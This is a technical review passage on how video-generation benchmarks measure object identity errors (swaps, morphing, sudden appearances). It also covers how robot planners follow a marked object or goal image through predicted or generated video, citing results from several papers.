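1. A detector finds the relevant subjects, including those that enter after the first frame.
2. SAM 2, a segmentation model, outlines each subject and follows it from frame to frame. The result is one track per subject.
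3. DINOv3, a newer version of DINO, computes features for the cut-out image of the subject in each frame.
4. The program compares these features along the track and checks how the track begins and ends.

When a small cup turns into another cup, the whole frame barely changes but most of the cup's cut-out does, so the change should affect this method's score more than a whole-frame score.

DynSC-Eval checks for three kinds of event. A *sudden appearance* is a track that begins away from the edges of the frame and the start of the video, with no matching object in the previous frame. A *sudden disappearance* is the reverse. A *severe mutation* is a change in a subject's features between neighbouring moments that exceeds a threshold. In the general tests, the threshold is a cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) of 0.35.

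The events and distances feed into six measures:

| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Spike rate | Share of tracks with at least one event |
| Event rate | Number of events per 100 seconds of track |
| Mean adjacent drift | Average distance between neighbouring moments |
| Endpoint drift | Distance between the start and the end of a track |
| Mean reference drift | Average distance from the start of a track |
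| Worst-frame drift | Largest distance from the start of a track |

The last three measures apply only to tracks of at least 16 frames. For all three, the "start" is an average over the first four usable frames, so one odd frame has less influence.

Zhang, Zhu and Chen tested the measures on 30-second animations in which 20 coloured shapes enter one after another. They corrupted between none and half of the shapes. Each corrupted shape slowly changed into a different shape, and it also appeared abruptly, vanished abruptly or turned into a star for half a second.

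A perfect spike rate would equal the share of corrupted shapes. The measured rate matched this share with an R² of 0.995, and was 48.3% when half of the shapes were corrupted. VBench's subject consistency score barely changed. In a separate test with only gradual changes, the spike rate stayed below 2%, while endpoint drift rose from 0.10 to 0.25. An evaluator therefore needs one measure for sudden errors and another for gradual ones.

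The animations are an easy case, though, because the shapes travel along two paths that never meet and no two shapes exchange identities. The R² of 0.995 is good evidence that DynSC-Eval detects abrupt changes to objects in plain view, but the animations don't test whether it detects swaps.

### What current generators do

Zhang, Zhu and Chen also applied their measures to commercial and open models, using 100 prompts about animals, pedestrians, football and driving. The table shows most of the models they tested. A higher VBench score means greater consistency, while lower values are better in the other three columns.

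| Model | Length | Tracks with an event | Events per 100 s of track | Endpoint drift | VBench subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan-2.1-14B | 5 s | 19.6% | 8.3 | 0.31 | 92.63 |
| SANA-2B | 5 s | 19.3% | 7.2 | 0.30 | 94.10 |
| MiniMax H3 | 5 s | 13.8% | 4.4 | 0.27 | 94.65 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 5 s | 13.2% | 4.9 | 0.25 | 93.92 |
| Kling 3.0 | 5 s | 14.1% | 5.0 | 0.25 | 94.52 |
| MiniMax H3 | 15 s | 19.1% | 4.7 | 0.33 | 92.73 |
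| Seedance 2.0 | 15 s | 16.3% | 4.3 | 0.33 | 92.07 |
| Kling 3.0 | 15 s | 16.9% | 3.7 | 0.30 | 93.56 |
| LongLive | 60 s | 46.5% | 8.4 | 0.45 | 97.98 |
| Helios | 60 s | 28.7% | 9.1 | 0.37 | 94.33 |
| LingBot-World 2.0 | 60 s | 33.5% | 11.0 | 0.48 | 94.16 |

LongLive has the highest VBench score but also the largest share of tracks with an event (46%, compared with 14% for Kling 3.0 at 5 seconds). Someone who relied on VBench would choose LongLive over Kling. LongLive also has the lowest dynamic degree of the models tested (84%), so limited motion may explain part of its high VBench score.

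The gap between 46% and 14% exaggerates how much worse LongLive is at any given moment, because a longer track has more time for something to go wrong. Per second of track, events are about 1.7 times as frequent in LongLive's videos as in Kling's 5-second videos. When the three commercial models' videos grow from 5 to 15 seconds, more of their tracks also contain an event, but events per second rise slightly for MiniMax H3 and fall for the other two. Endpoint drift increases for all three, which suggests that appearance gradually changes over a longer video.

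These figures don't directly measure identity errors. The table combines all three kinds of event, so a pedestrian who vanishes counts the same as a car that turns into another car. It also has no row for real footage, which would show how many events come from detector or tracker mistakes. Drift can also occur without an identity error. The uncorrupted shapes in the animations had an endpoint drift of 0.10, and the features of a real dog turning to face the camera would probably change far more.

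### When an object goes out of sight

Several prompts ask for subjects that overlap and then separate, such as football players converging on the ball. During an overlap, one player may hide another and interrupt the hidden player's track. Zhang, Zhu and Chen mention occlusion as one reason the set of visible subjects changes, and they assign a new track to any newly observed object. Their appendix gives no rule for whether an object that comes out from behind another continues an old track or starts a new one.

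The choice matters for swaps. Suppose a red ball and a blue ball roll behind a screen, and each should come out on the far side from where it entered. The generator exchanges their colours while they are hidden. What DynSC-Eval records then depends on the tracker:

| What the tracker does | What DynSC-Eval records |
|---|---|
| Continues each track along the ball's expected path | The red ball turns blue and the blue one red, which may count as two mutations |
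| Continues each track by colour | Each ball looks the same as before, so there is no mutation |
| Starts two new tracks | The program makes no comparison between the old balls and the new ones |

Only the first behaviour reveals the swap. The new tracks in the last row might produce events, because the old tracks end and the new ones begin in the middle of the frame. But a correct video could produce the same events, and they wouldn't show that the colours had swapped.

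Another WorldArena measure, which compares the path of the robot's arm with a reference, handles gaps differently. Shang and colleagues fill any missing positions with a straight line. That is reasonable for an arm, since another arm is unlikely to replace it. For the two balls, a straight line would connect the place where one ball went out of sight to the place where a ball came out. This would assume that they are the same ball, which is what the evaluator wants to test.

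### Training a generator on the score

A consistency score can also serve as a training signal. Zhang, Zhu and Chen adapted two small generators, Wan-2.1-1.3B and SANA-2B, to driving videos, then trained both with DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement learning method that contrasts videos with high and low rewards. The reward combined the spike rate, mean adjacent drift, worst-frame drift and mean reference drift. They heavily penalized videos without any trackable vehicle, because otherwise the generators could have avoided low rewards by producing empty roads.

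After 75 training steps, the six measures fell by an average of 13.82% for Wan and 5.66% for SANA on 100 videos not used in training. For Wan, the share of tracks with an event fell from 25.6% to 22.2%, while dynamic degree stayed at 92%.

When the reward included only the spike rate and adjacent drift, Wan's dynamic degree fell from 92% to 85%, so part of the improvement came from generating less motion. With only the two long-term measures, the spike rate rose slightly, to 26.9%. The combined reward avoided both problems.

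The main weakness of this result is that the same measures supplied both the reward and most of the evidence of improvement. Training can reduce only errors that lower the reward. If two similar cars exchange identities and the tracker continues each track by appearance, the reward doesn't fall, so training doesn't discourage the swap. A separate test that detects swaps would show whether the training reduces them.

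### Counting, detecting and measuring shape

*VBench-2.0* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) includes another kind of measure, called instance preservation, which uses an object detector to count the objects in every frame. The prompts involve fast motion, collisions and other situations in which objects tend to merge or multiply. Four models that are now well out of date (CogVideoX-1.5, HunyuanVideo, Sora and Kling 1.6) scored between 71% and 76%.

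Counting objects directly tests for duplication and disappearance. It misses swaps and replacements, because both leave the number of objects unchanged. It can also miss a duplication that coincides with a disappearance. For example, if a red ball and a blue ball go behind a screen and two red balls come out, there are still two balls.

Two other VBench-2.0 measures have similar gaps. One compares a person's face with the face in the first frame, but it excludes any stretch of video with more than one person, so it can't detect two people exchanging faces. The other uses prompts such as a dog that starts on the right of an apple and moves to its left. Zheng and colleagues ask a vision-language model about the start and end of each video, and they state that they don't check whether the dog moved or a second dog appeared, so a video with a duplicated dog can get full marks.

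MemoBench, whose clips take an object out of view and bring it back, has two scores that seem closer to measuring identity. The reappearance score is the fraction of frames after the camera returns in which a detector finds the object, multiplied by the detector's average confidence in those frames. If the detector finds a candle in 30 of 40 frames with an average confidence of 0.8, the score is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. Any candle counts, and a second one doesn't lower the score, because Chen and colleagues keep only the most confident detection in each frame.

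Their object identity score compares small patches of the returning view with patches of the first frame:

*O* = 0.7 × (average similarity) + 0.3 × (lowest similarity)

The score uses only the 40% of patches that match best. Chen and colleagues intend this to focus the score on the object that persists, but it could easily exclude that object instead. Suppose a cup fills 5% of the picture and comes back as a different cup in front of the same wall. The wall has more than enough well-matched patches to fill the 40%, so the patches that show the new cup affect neither the average nor the minimum. Like VBench's formula, the score can also reward a lack of motion. LTX-Video, which hardly moved its camera, scored highest.

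Geometric measures are better at detecting changes in shape. *GeCo* (Gu, Hur and colleagues, 2025) introduces one for static scenes filmed by a moving camera. It estimates the camera's motion and the depth of each surface, then checks whether each pixel moves as the camera's motion predicts and whether the surface at that pixel is as far away as the other frames imply. The depth check also works where the surface is hidden in one of the frames.

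Gu and colleagues tested the motion check on clips in which they had slightly warped the object in one frame. It identified the warped frame in 71.6% of single-object clips and 89.2% of indoor clips. MEt3R, an earlier measure that aligns frames in three dimensions and compares their DINO features, identified it in only 6.8% and 15.4%. The clips averaged 20 frames, so a random guess would be right about 5% of the time. These results are direct evidence that comparing DINO features can miss a subtle change of shape.

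The other dataset, OccluBench, covers occlusion. The camera shows an empty spot, then something hides it, and when the spot comes back into view there is a new object on it. The depth check suits this error because the new object is closer to the camera than the empty surface was.

Swaps are harder for GeCo to detect. If a red ball and a blue ball of the same size exchange places behind a screen, the depths stay the same, but the motion check might still detect the swap if it compares frames from before and after the occlusion and matches the balls by colour. If the balls are identical, neither check can detect the swap. GeCo also assumes that nothing in the scene moves, so in a shell game it would count the correct movement of the cups as an error.

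### Errors by trackers and language models

A measure that follows objects relies on a tracker, which can confuse two similar objects when they cross. The evaluation can then report swaps that never happened and miss real ones. Suppose a generator swaps two cups in 5% of clips, and a tracker independently confuses them in 10%. The evaluation reports a swap if exactly one of these errors occurs, which happens in 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14% of clips. Only about a third of the reported swaps are real. If both errors occur in the same clip, they cancel out and the evaluation misses the swap.

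Vision-language models are an alternative, but *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* found most of them weak at this task. Judges also often receive a sample of frames instead of the whole clip, which can add to the problem. Eight evenly spaced frames from a 5-second video are about 0.7 seconds apart. Two identical cups can swap places in that time, and the frames before and after will look the same.

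The judge's instructions also matter. Shang and colleagues use a vision-language model to rate robot videos, and their prompt tells it to assume nothing about parts it can't see. The rule is sensible because it discourages the model from inventing evidence. But the prompt would be a poor choice for a test of hidden objects, since a judge has to infer the contents of a closed box from earlier frames.

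MemoBench filters its questions in a way that can remove those its judge model is bad at answering. A language model writes 24 yes-or-no questions for each clip. Chen and colleagues then discard any question that the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answers wrongly about the real reference video, and any that fails to penalise known errors in a set of flawed clips. Both filters make the remaining questions more reliable. However, if the judge can't follow two similar objects through an occlusion, questions that require this are among the most likely to be discarded.

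In the human check, people agreed with the expected answers 92.9% of the time, but they were answering questions about the reference videos, in which nothing goes wrong. This high agreement shows that the questions are clear, but not how often the judge notices that a generated video has swapped two objects.

### Measuring swaps with two boxes

An evaluator detecting swaps can avoid much of this difficulty by designing a scene that makes each tool's task easy. The two-object probe's scene, with a red ball and a blue ball in two identical boxes, also works here because the boxes stay in view throughout, so a tracker never has to follow a hidden object.

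The generator receives the video up to the moment when the closed boxes start to change places. The evaluation then has four steps:

1. **Check the event.** Keep only videos in which the boxes change places and open, and report how many fail. Otherwise a model could succeed by leaving the boxes where they are.
2. **Follow the boxes in the generated video.** The planned path isn't enough, because the generator may move the boxes differently, and the right answer depends on where they actually went.
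3. **Identify the contents.** When the boxes open, a detector or a vision-language model needs to name only the colour in each box. *Ask About the Right Moment* divides the work between a tracker and a language model in a similar way.
4. **Measure the tracker's own error rate.** Run it on computer-rendered clips of the same kind, for which the correct answer is known.

Suppose the evaluator generates 200 videos, and the boxes change places and open in 160 of them. The results might be:

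| Contents when the boxes open | Videos |
|---|---|
| The right ball in each box | 92 |
| The two balls exchanged | 44 |
| Two balls of the same colour | 10 |
| One or both balls missing | 14 |

Two balls come out in 146 of the 160 videos, so the model preserves the number of balls 91% of the time. The test of whether it tracks which ball is where should use only the 136 videos with one red ball and one blue ball. The balls appear exchanged in 44 of these, or 32%. A model that placed the balls at random would exchange them in about 50%, and a model that always left each ball on its original side would exchange them in 100%.

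If the tracker confuses the boxes in 10% of the rendered clips, some of those 44 exchanges are tracker errors. The true rate *e* then satisfies 0.9*e* + 0.1(1 − *e*) = 0.32, which gives about 28%. With 136 videos, the margin of error is roughly 10 percentage points, small enough to distinguish the model from one that guesses but not from one with a true rate of 25%.

People can check a sample of the videos. WROP's raters chose the better of two continuations, but here it works better to ask only which colour came out of the box that started on the left. When a rater's answer differs from the automatic result, the evaluator can watch that video to see whether the generator or the tracker lost the box.

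The more common scores are still useful for other errors in the same videos. Counting objects would catch the 14 videos with missing balls, and endpoint drift along the boxes' tracks would show whether the boxes changed. But for the 44 apparent exchanges, the count would be perfect, and VBench's subject consistency could be higher than for the 92 correct videos.

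## Planning with a point or object followed through predicted video

Some robot planners mark an object before predicting any frames, then follow it through the predicted video. The goal is therefore tied to that particular object, whereas a goal image shows only how the scene should look. If the scene contains two identical cups, the mark is on only one of them, and the plan depends on the mark staying with that cup.

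### A marked pixel and a destination

*Self-Supervised Visual Planning with Temporal Skip Connections* (Ebert, Finn and colleagues, 2017) describes an early system of this kind. A robot arm pushed objects around a table. The user clicked on a pixel of an object and on the place where it should go. The video model had learned from 44,000 unlabeled recordings of the arm moving at random.

The model predicts frames of 64 by 64 pixels by rearranging the pixels of the frame before:

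*Î*(t+1) = Σ *M*(i) × *Ĩ*(i, t), summed from i = 1 to *N*

Each *Ĩ*(i, t) is the previous frame after one transformation, such as a small shift to the left. The mask *M*(i) sets how much that version contributes at each location. Ideally, one transformation moves the arm, another moves the object it pushes, and another leaves the table where it is.

The same transformations and masks also move a probability map for the marked pixel. The map starts with a probability of 1 at the marked pixel and 0 everywhere else. If the model shifts a cup three pixels to the left, the probability on the cup shifts with it. The map therefore records which object the goal refers to, separately from what the object looks like.

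The planner scores a sequence of actions by the expected distance between the marked pixel *d* and the goal *g*, added up over the predicted steps:

*c* = Σ E[‖*d*(t) − *g*‖]

It searches for a sequence with a low cost using the cross-entropy method, which samples at random and then concentrates on whatever worked best:

1. Draw 200 action sequences from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution.
2. Predict the result of each sequence and calculate its cost.
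3. Fit a new Gaussian to the ten sequences with the lowest cost, so that the next samples resemble them.
4. Repeat, for three rounds in total.

The robot executes the first action of the plan, takes a new image and plans again, as in any model predictive control. The search favours predicted futures in which the marked pixel ends up near the goal, so with 600 to choose from, it can easily pick one in which the pixel gets there only because of a prediction error.

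### How the probability leaves with the arm

Ebert and colleagues traced many planning failures to one such error. The older model, dynamic neural advection (DNA), builds each frame only from the one before it. When the arm passes between the camera and the marked object, the prediction goes wrong in three steps:

1. The predicted frame shows the arm where the object was, so the object's pixels are no longer in it.
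2. The model builds the next frame from this one. When the arm moves on, there are no object pixels left to bring back.
3. The probability at the covered location now moves with the pixels that cover it, which belong to the arm.

Because the model rescales the probability map to add up to 1 at every step, the map can't show that an object is missing. When probability leaves the object, the map instead shows the object in the wrong place, moving with the arm.

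Suppose the object is 30 pixels from its goal. In one candidate plan, the arm passes in front of the object without touching it and stops at the goal. The object doesn't move, but 60% of its predicted probability moves to the goal with the arm. If the planner scores only the last predicted step, the expected distance is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 30 = 12 pixels. In another plan, the arm pushes the object 10 pixels closer in full view, so the expected distance is 20 pixels. The planner chooses the first plan because its expected distance is lower, even though the arm never touches the object.

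In this system, a new observation doesn't correct this, even though the camera still shows the object 30 pixels from the goal. Nothing links the marked object to the new image, and each planning cycle takes its starting map from the previous cycle's prediction instead, so the misplaced probability carries over.

### Copying from the first real frame

The repair is a second source of pixels. The skip connection neural advection model (SNA) adds the first image of the rollout to the mixture:

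*Î*(t+1) = *M*(N+1) × *I*(0) + Σ *M*(i) × *Ĩ*(i, t)

The model predicts every image in the sequence except *I*(0), which is real. Once the arm has moved away, the extra mask *M*(N+1) can fill the uncovered area from *I*(0), where the object is still visible. The map can recover in the same way. In one example with a stationary green object, the probability at the object's true location fell under both SNA and DNA while the arm covered it. After the arm moved away, the probability rose again under SNA but stayed low under DNA. With full recovery, the empty sweep in the illustration would have an expected distance of 30 pixels, and the planner would choose the real push.

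This version assumes that hidden objects stay still for the length of the prediction. If a ball is shut in a box and the box then moves, *I*(0) still shows the ball where it started, so a model that relied on the copy would bring it back in the wrong place. Ebert and colleagues also describe a general version that can transform and copy pixels from every earlier frame, but the simple version worked about as well on their tasks.

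### What the pushing trials measured

The main benchmark had 20 combinations of objects and goals. The table gives the average distance from the goal, in pixels, after the robot finished pushing.

| Method | Objects seen in training | New objects |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 29.4 | not reported |
| DNA with the earlier cost | 25.9 | 24.6 |
| DNA with expected distance | 9.2 | 17.5 |
| SNA with expected distance | 13.0 | 18.2 |

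SNA did not beat DNA here. On familiar objects, it ended 13.0 pixels from the goal on average, compared with 9.2 for DNA, a gap that Ebert and colleagues consider too small to be significant given the spread of the results. The large improvement came from the new cost function. The earlier cost function rewarded only the probability of reaching the goal pixel itself, so it gave little guidance when the goal was far away. Nothing covered the marked object in these tasks, so they could not show whether SNA's fix for occlusion works.

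A second task did test it. The robot had to push one object around an obstacle without disturbing the obstacle. The user marked a pixel on each, and the obstacle's goal was its current position. The gripper could cover the obstacle while passing it. The task used eight arrangements, with two familiar objects and two new ones.

| Model | Target moved closer (familiar objects) | Target moved closer (new objects) | Obstacle displaced (familiar objects) | Obstacle displaced (new objects) |
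|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA | 3.5 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| SNA | 8.2 | 10.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

The values are again in pixels. The planner usually found a way around the obstacle with SNA but mostly failed to with DNA. This is probably because DNA moves the obstacle's probability along with the arm when the arm covers the obstacle. A harmless path then appears to drag the obstacle away, so the planner penalizes it. In the illustration, the same tracking error had the opposite effect and made a useless action look good.

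The test used only eight arrangements, but the difference in how far the target moved is large. The result does not establish identity persistence, though. The hidden object stood still, so a model could pass by recording what was at each location. In Ebert and colleagues' example, the two objects, a brown stuffed animal and a blue power drill, also looked different. SNA lost track of the object after repeated occlusions, and its map could drift off the object because nothing compared the map with new camera images.

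### Finding the object again during execution

*Visual Foresight* (Ebert, Finn and colleagues, 2018) added that comparison. A second network, the registration network, estimates how far each pixel has moved between the first camera image and the current one. The planner uses the shift around the marked pixel to locate the point in the current image, and starts its next prediction from there. If the user also supplies a goal image with the object marked in it, the network can match the current image to that as well. This helps near the end of a push, when the scene looks more like the goal than the start.

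The network trains without labels. It receives two frames from the robot's own recordings, up to eight steps apart, and learns shifts that turn one into the other. The loss is mainly the colour difference between the shifted frame and the real one.

Whether this matters depends on the length of the task. A push counted as successful if the object ended within 15 pixels (about 7.5 cm) of the goal.

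| How the planner updated the object's location | 15 cm pushes | 30 cm pushes |
|---|---|---|
| The video model's own predictions | 83% | 20% |
| A standard tracker from the OpenCV software library | 83% | 45% |
| The registration network | 83% | 66% |

The 20 long pushes are the better evidence. If the robot attempted each one once, the registration network succeeded about 13 times, the OpenCV tracker nine times and the video model's own predictions four times. The gap between 13 and four is unlikely to be chance, while the gap between 13 and nine could be. In a separate demonstration, a person knocked a stuffed animal out of the gripper, and the robot picked it up again and carried on. A planner that relied on its own predictions would have no way of learning that the toy had fallen. (*Visual Foresight* also includes a comparison of DNA and SNA on the obstacle task, but its figures are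 those of the 2017 trials with new objects, so they are not a replication.)

Similar objects remain a problem because the network's success is measured by colour. The planner weights each match in inverse proportion to its colour error. Suppose a scene has two identical red cups, and the match with the start image lands on the wrong cup, which is in good light, with an error of 0.02. The match with the goal image lands on the right cup, which is in shadow, with an error of 0.08. The weights are 50/(50 + 12.5) = 0.8 for the wrong cup and 0.2 for the right one, so four-fifths of the planner's cost refers to a cup the user didn't mark. Ebert and colleagues acknowledge that when several objects have the same colour, the network may point to the wrong one.

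They also state that every target must stay visible throughout execution. The planner can predict past a brief occlusion, but the registration network can only find what the camera shows. The system therefore can't put an object in a box and close the lid, or play any version of the shell game.

### Taking an object's path from a generated video

Newer systems use a general video generator to make a video of the task being done, usually by a human hand, instead of predicting the results of many possible robot actions. They extract the object's path from the video, and the robot moves the real object along that path. An early example is RIGVid, from *Robotic Manipulation by Imitating Generated Videos Without Physical Demonstrations* (2025), which tracks the object's position and orientation. Its success rate rose with the quality of the generated videos.

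Dream2Flow, from Dharmarajan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Dream2Flow*, follows many points on the object instead. To put bread in a bowl, it works as follows:

1. A video generator such as Veo 3 receives a picture of the table and a prompt asking for one hand to grab the bread and place it in the green bowl.
2. A detector and SAM 2 outline the bread in the first frame.
3. CoTracker3, a program that follows points through video, tracks points on the bread. Another program estimates their depth in each frame, and the robot's depth camera supplies the scale. The result is a three-dimensional path for every point, which Dharmarajan and colleagues call 3D object flow.
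4. The robot grasps the real bread near the place where the generated thumb touched it. The planner then looks for a smooth movement that keeps each point of the bread close to its path.

The objective in the last step sums the squared distances ‖*x*(i) − *P*(i)‖² between point *i* on the real bread and point *i* in the video. The system records identity only through the shared index *i*. The index is correct in the first frame, which is a real photograph. After that, it stays correct only if the generator keeps drawing the same bread and the tracker stays on it.

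Both kinds of break occurred. In one predicted video, the bread turned into a stack of crackers, and the tracker lost its points. In another, a second green bowl appeared, and the real robot dropped the bread onto the table instead of into the bowl.

The second failure is more instructive because the tracker may have worked correctly. The bread may have stayed the same object along an unbroken path, but the path ended at a bowl that existed only in the video. Dream2Flow tracks the object that moves but not the one that receives it. The 2017 pixel planner couldn't make this error because the user set the destination as a location in the real image, which an extra bowl in a prediction couldn't change.

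Dharmarajan and colleagues counted the causes of failure in 60 trials with a real robot. Twelve failures came from the generated video, and in half of these, about a tenth of all trials, an object morphed or a new one appeared. Four came from extracting the motion, when an object rotated sharply or went out of view for a time and its points never became visible again. Another four came from the robot's own movements, all in a task of covering a bowl with a scarf.

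Morphing also caused problems in a simulated task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. In six of the videos generated by Wan2.1, the block changed shape so much that tracking failed. The robot succeeded in 52 of 100 trials with Wan2.1 and in 31 with Kling 2.1, whose videos had more morphing. On a real toaster oven, Kling 2.1 did better than Wan2.1, with 4 successes in 10 trials against 2, and Veo 3 had 8. The usual faults in the toaster oven videos were a moving camera and a door that turned on the wrong axis, which are not identity errors.

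Occlusion is harder to judge from these trials. When most of the points disappear, they contribute little to the objective the planner minimizes, and the planner moves smoothly from one well-tracked stretch to the next. This made Dream2Flow more reliable than two alternatives that estimate a single rigid movement from the points still visible. It also means that the method relies on the object being the same before and after the occlusion. Dharmarajan and colleagues note that the system performs poorly when a hand covers most of a small object.

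The pushing systems could compensate for such errors by replanning often, but this method is too slow for that. Producing the object flow takes 3 to 11 minutes, mostly to generate the video, so a robot cannot request a new flow after every action.

### Rejecting bad videos before the robot moves

If acting on a bad video could have serious consequences, it makes sense to generate several and discard the faulty ones. Two systems from 2026 do this, using different tests to identify faulty videos.

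*EmboAlign* (Zhang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) first ranks the candidate videos by V-JEPA 2's prediction error, on the assumption that a morphing object is hard to predict. It then checks the videos in that order against a list of requirements. A vision-language model writes these as small functions of the positions of points on all the relevant objects, including those that should stay still. Each function *c* is zero or negative when the video meets the requirement, and the penalty is the sum of max(0, *c*)² over all requirements and frames. The robot uses the first video whose penalty is low enough.

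In one example, the instruction was to put a green block on a red one, and EmboAlign rejected four of six videos. A block lost its shape in one, the red block vanished in another, the green block landed off-centre in a third, and the red block moved when it should have stayed still in the fourth. The last error is about which object the instruction means, and a planner that followed only the green block might have missed it. A similar requirement on the bowl could have caught Dream2Flow's misplaced bread.

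The robot attempted six tasks ten times each. It succeeded in 23.3% of trials when it used unchecked videos and in 48.3% when it used only videos that had passed the check. Also adjusting the robot's movement to satisfy the same requirements raised this to 68.3%. The full system's success varied with the generator, from 41 of 60 trials with the default to 33 with Wan2.2 and 32 with Cosmos 2.5.

These figures don't separate the effects of the two checks, but V-JEPA 2's poor results on IntPhys 2 and in the belief probe give reason to doubt that its ranking helps much against identity errors. The requirements on tracked points probably help more, but six of the 19 remaining failures still came from faulty videos that had passed the checks. Five others came from the vision-language model confusing the numbered labels on nearby points, so the system could lose the right object in the first frame,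 before any prediction.

*GenVid2Robot* (Huang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) generates five videos per task with Kling 1.6, now an old model, and uses a vision-language model to remove those in which the object's identity or shape changes. The main test is geometric. CoTracker follows points on the object through each remaining video, and a depth camera has measured their positions in the real first frame. For every later frame, the program looks for one rigid movement, a rotation plus a shift, that would carry all the points to their tracked positions. It rejects the video if the points are off by 5 pixels or more on average, or by 12 or more in the worst frame, or if too few points stay visible for too long. If no video passes, the robot doesn't move.

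The geometric test improved all four tasks:

| Task | Without the test | With the test |
|---|---|---|
| Pouring | 75% | 90% |
| Lifting | 80% | 90% |
| Delivering a tool | 70% | 85% |
| Sweeping | 60% | 80% |

Each task had 20 trials, so the totals are 57 and 69 successes out of 80. In eight of the 11 remaining failures, the movement was valid but took the arm to the limit of its reach. Two came from losing too many tracked points, and one from a faulty grasp. None came from confusing two objects, but Huang, Yuan and colleagues do not describe any trials designed to cause such confusion.

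A test of rigid motion should catch bread that turns into crackers, because the points no longer keep their distances from one another. It is much weaker against other identity errors:

- **Replacement by a lookalike.** If an identical cup takes the first one's place and the tracker's points land on the matching spots, one rigid movement still fits. Even a sudden jump need not lead to rejection, because smoothness only affects the ranking of videos that have already passed.
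- **Change of size.** A flat object that doubles in width looks almost the same as one that has come twice as close to the camera. The test has real depths only for the first frame, so it can accept the change as a movement.
- **Errors in other objects.** The points are all on the object that the robot handles. A second bowl would leave them undisturbed, and only the vision-language model could catch it.

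Huang, Yuan and colleagues acknowledge another difficulty with symmetrical and plain objects. The points on these objects are hard to tell apart, so the estimated movement becomes unstable. Plain, round cups like those in the shell game are close to the worst case.

Filtering also can't help once the robot is moving. GenVid2Robot corrects the gripper's distance from the camera by at most 1 cm during execution. If the object slides sideways, the system has to start again from a new image, and in one timed trial the preparation took about seven minutes.

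Super-Mimic, the system described in *From Watch to Imagine* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), limits the damage from deformed objects by dividing a long task into short subtasks. It generates a separate video for each subtask, such as moving one piece of fruit into a container, and tracks the target object through it. After the robot acts, a vision-language model checks the real result, and the system either moves on to the next subtask or plans again. A deformed object can still make the path tracked in one video unusable, which Ye and colleagues list among their main types of failure without giving a count. But the next video starts from a real image, so the deformation doesn't carry over.

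Super-Mimic also doesn't carry the link to a particular object from one subtask to the next, because its plan identifies each target by a description. A description is enough for sorting fruit, where any apple will do. But if the robot put a coin in one of two identical boxes during an earlier subtask, "the box" doesn't specify which one.

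## Planning toward a goal image when objects look alike

A goal image can be ambiguous in the same way as a description such as "the box", because more than one object may fit it. The pixel planners avoided this problem by starting from a mark on one particular object. Two later systems, DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC, specify the goal only with an image of the desired outcome. If the image shows a cup on a tray and the table holds two similar cups, the robot may put the wrong one on the tray and still match the image.

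### How the planner compares a prediction with the goal

Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, built a world model on DINOv2, a newer version of the network behind VBench's subject consistency score. DINOv2 divides an image into square patches and computes a feature vector for each. Zhou and colleagues left it unchanged and trained only a predictor, which estimates the next frame's features from a short history of features and actions. Like the pushing systems, the planner searches for actions with the cross-entropy method and replans from new images. It scores each sequence of actions by the squared distance between the features predicted for the last step, *T*, and the encoder's features for the goal image:

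*C* = ‖*ẑ*(T) − *z*(goal)‖²

V-JEPA 2-AC uses V-JEPA 2's encoder and adds up absolute differences instead of squared ones:

*E* = ‖*P*(*a*(1), …, *a*(T); *s*, *z*) − *z*(goal)‖₁

Here *z* stands for the features of the current frame, *s* for the position and state of the gripper, and *P* for the predictor, applied once per action. According to *V-JEPA 2* (2025), the features form a grid of 16 by 16 patches with 1,408 numbers each. The predictor learned from less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The robot executes only the first action of each plan, which moves the gripper by at most about 13 cm.

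Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, write out the squared cost for a similar planner:

*c* = 1/(*ND*) × Σ Σ (*ẑ*(i, j) − *z*(goal; i, j))²

The formula sums over the *N* patches and the *D* features of each patch, comparing each patch of the prediction with the patch at the same place in the goal image. It has no term for which cup on the table corresponds to the cup in the goal image. If the two cups look exactly alike and everything else matches, the cost is zero whichever cup is on the tray.

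### What a goal image specifies

A goal image can still show which of two identical cups to move, because it also shows where everything else should be. Suppose cup A is on the left of a table, cup B is in the middle and an empty tray is on the right. The goal image shows a cup on the tray, a cup in the middle and nothing on the left. Moving A to the tray matches this image. Moving B there leaves a cup on the left and none in the middle, so the result differs more from the goal image.

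This clue depends only on the cups' positions. If someone swaps A and B after the user takes the goal picture, the same picture leads the robot to B. Even without a swap, the robot could put B on the tray and then slide A into the middle, which takes longer but produces the same final image.

In pick-and-place tasks, V-JEPA 2-AC has more information about which object is meant, because the user supplies three goal images. The first shows the gripper grasping the object, the second shows the object near its destination, and the third shows the finished task. The planner works towards them in order, for 4, 10 and 4 steps. An image of the gripper around the left-hand cup identifies that cup by its position, and once the robot is holding the cup, the grip keeps it distinct from the others. This requires the cups to still be where they were when the user took the pictures.

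### Where the intended cup can get lost

Now suppose cup A has a small blue mark and the goal image shows the marked cup on the tray. The image specifies which cup belongs there, but the planner can still confuse that cup with another because of a failure in the encoder, the rollout or the cost.

If the encoder gives a marked cup and an unmarked cup the same features, no later step can recover the difference. Training the predictor doesn't reveal the fault because the encoder also computes the targets, which therefore lack the mark too. Lee, Suh and Lee (2026) argue in *Learning World Models through Contrastive Identification of Actions* that planning needs features that separate the goal from other states the robot could reach, and that learning to predict features does not by itself determine which distinctions those features keep.

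Image encoders can be imprecise even about things that matter in every task, such as the position of a robot's hand. In *Supervise What Decides Success*, Hara and Suzuki (2026) used linear regression to read that position from image features in a cube-stacking task. The typical error was 3.1 cm for a small DINOv2, 2.1 cm for a larger one and 4.0 cm for V-JEPA 2, while the task allowed only 2 cm. A more powerful readout might have done better, and the experiment didn't test whether the features identify a particular cup. Still, the result is a reason to test whether an encoder keeps a small mark rather than assume it does.

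The rollout can lose the cup even if the encoder represents it well. The predictor may lose a cup when the arm covers it, or move the mark from one cup to the other when the cups pass close together. The released V-JEPA 2 predictor lost hidden balls within a fraction of a second in most tests, but those tests did not include V-JEPA 2-AC, which has a different predictor.

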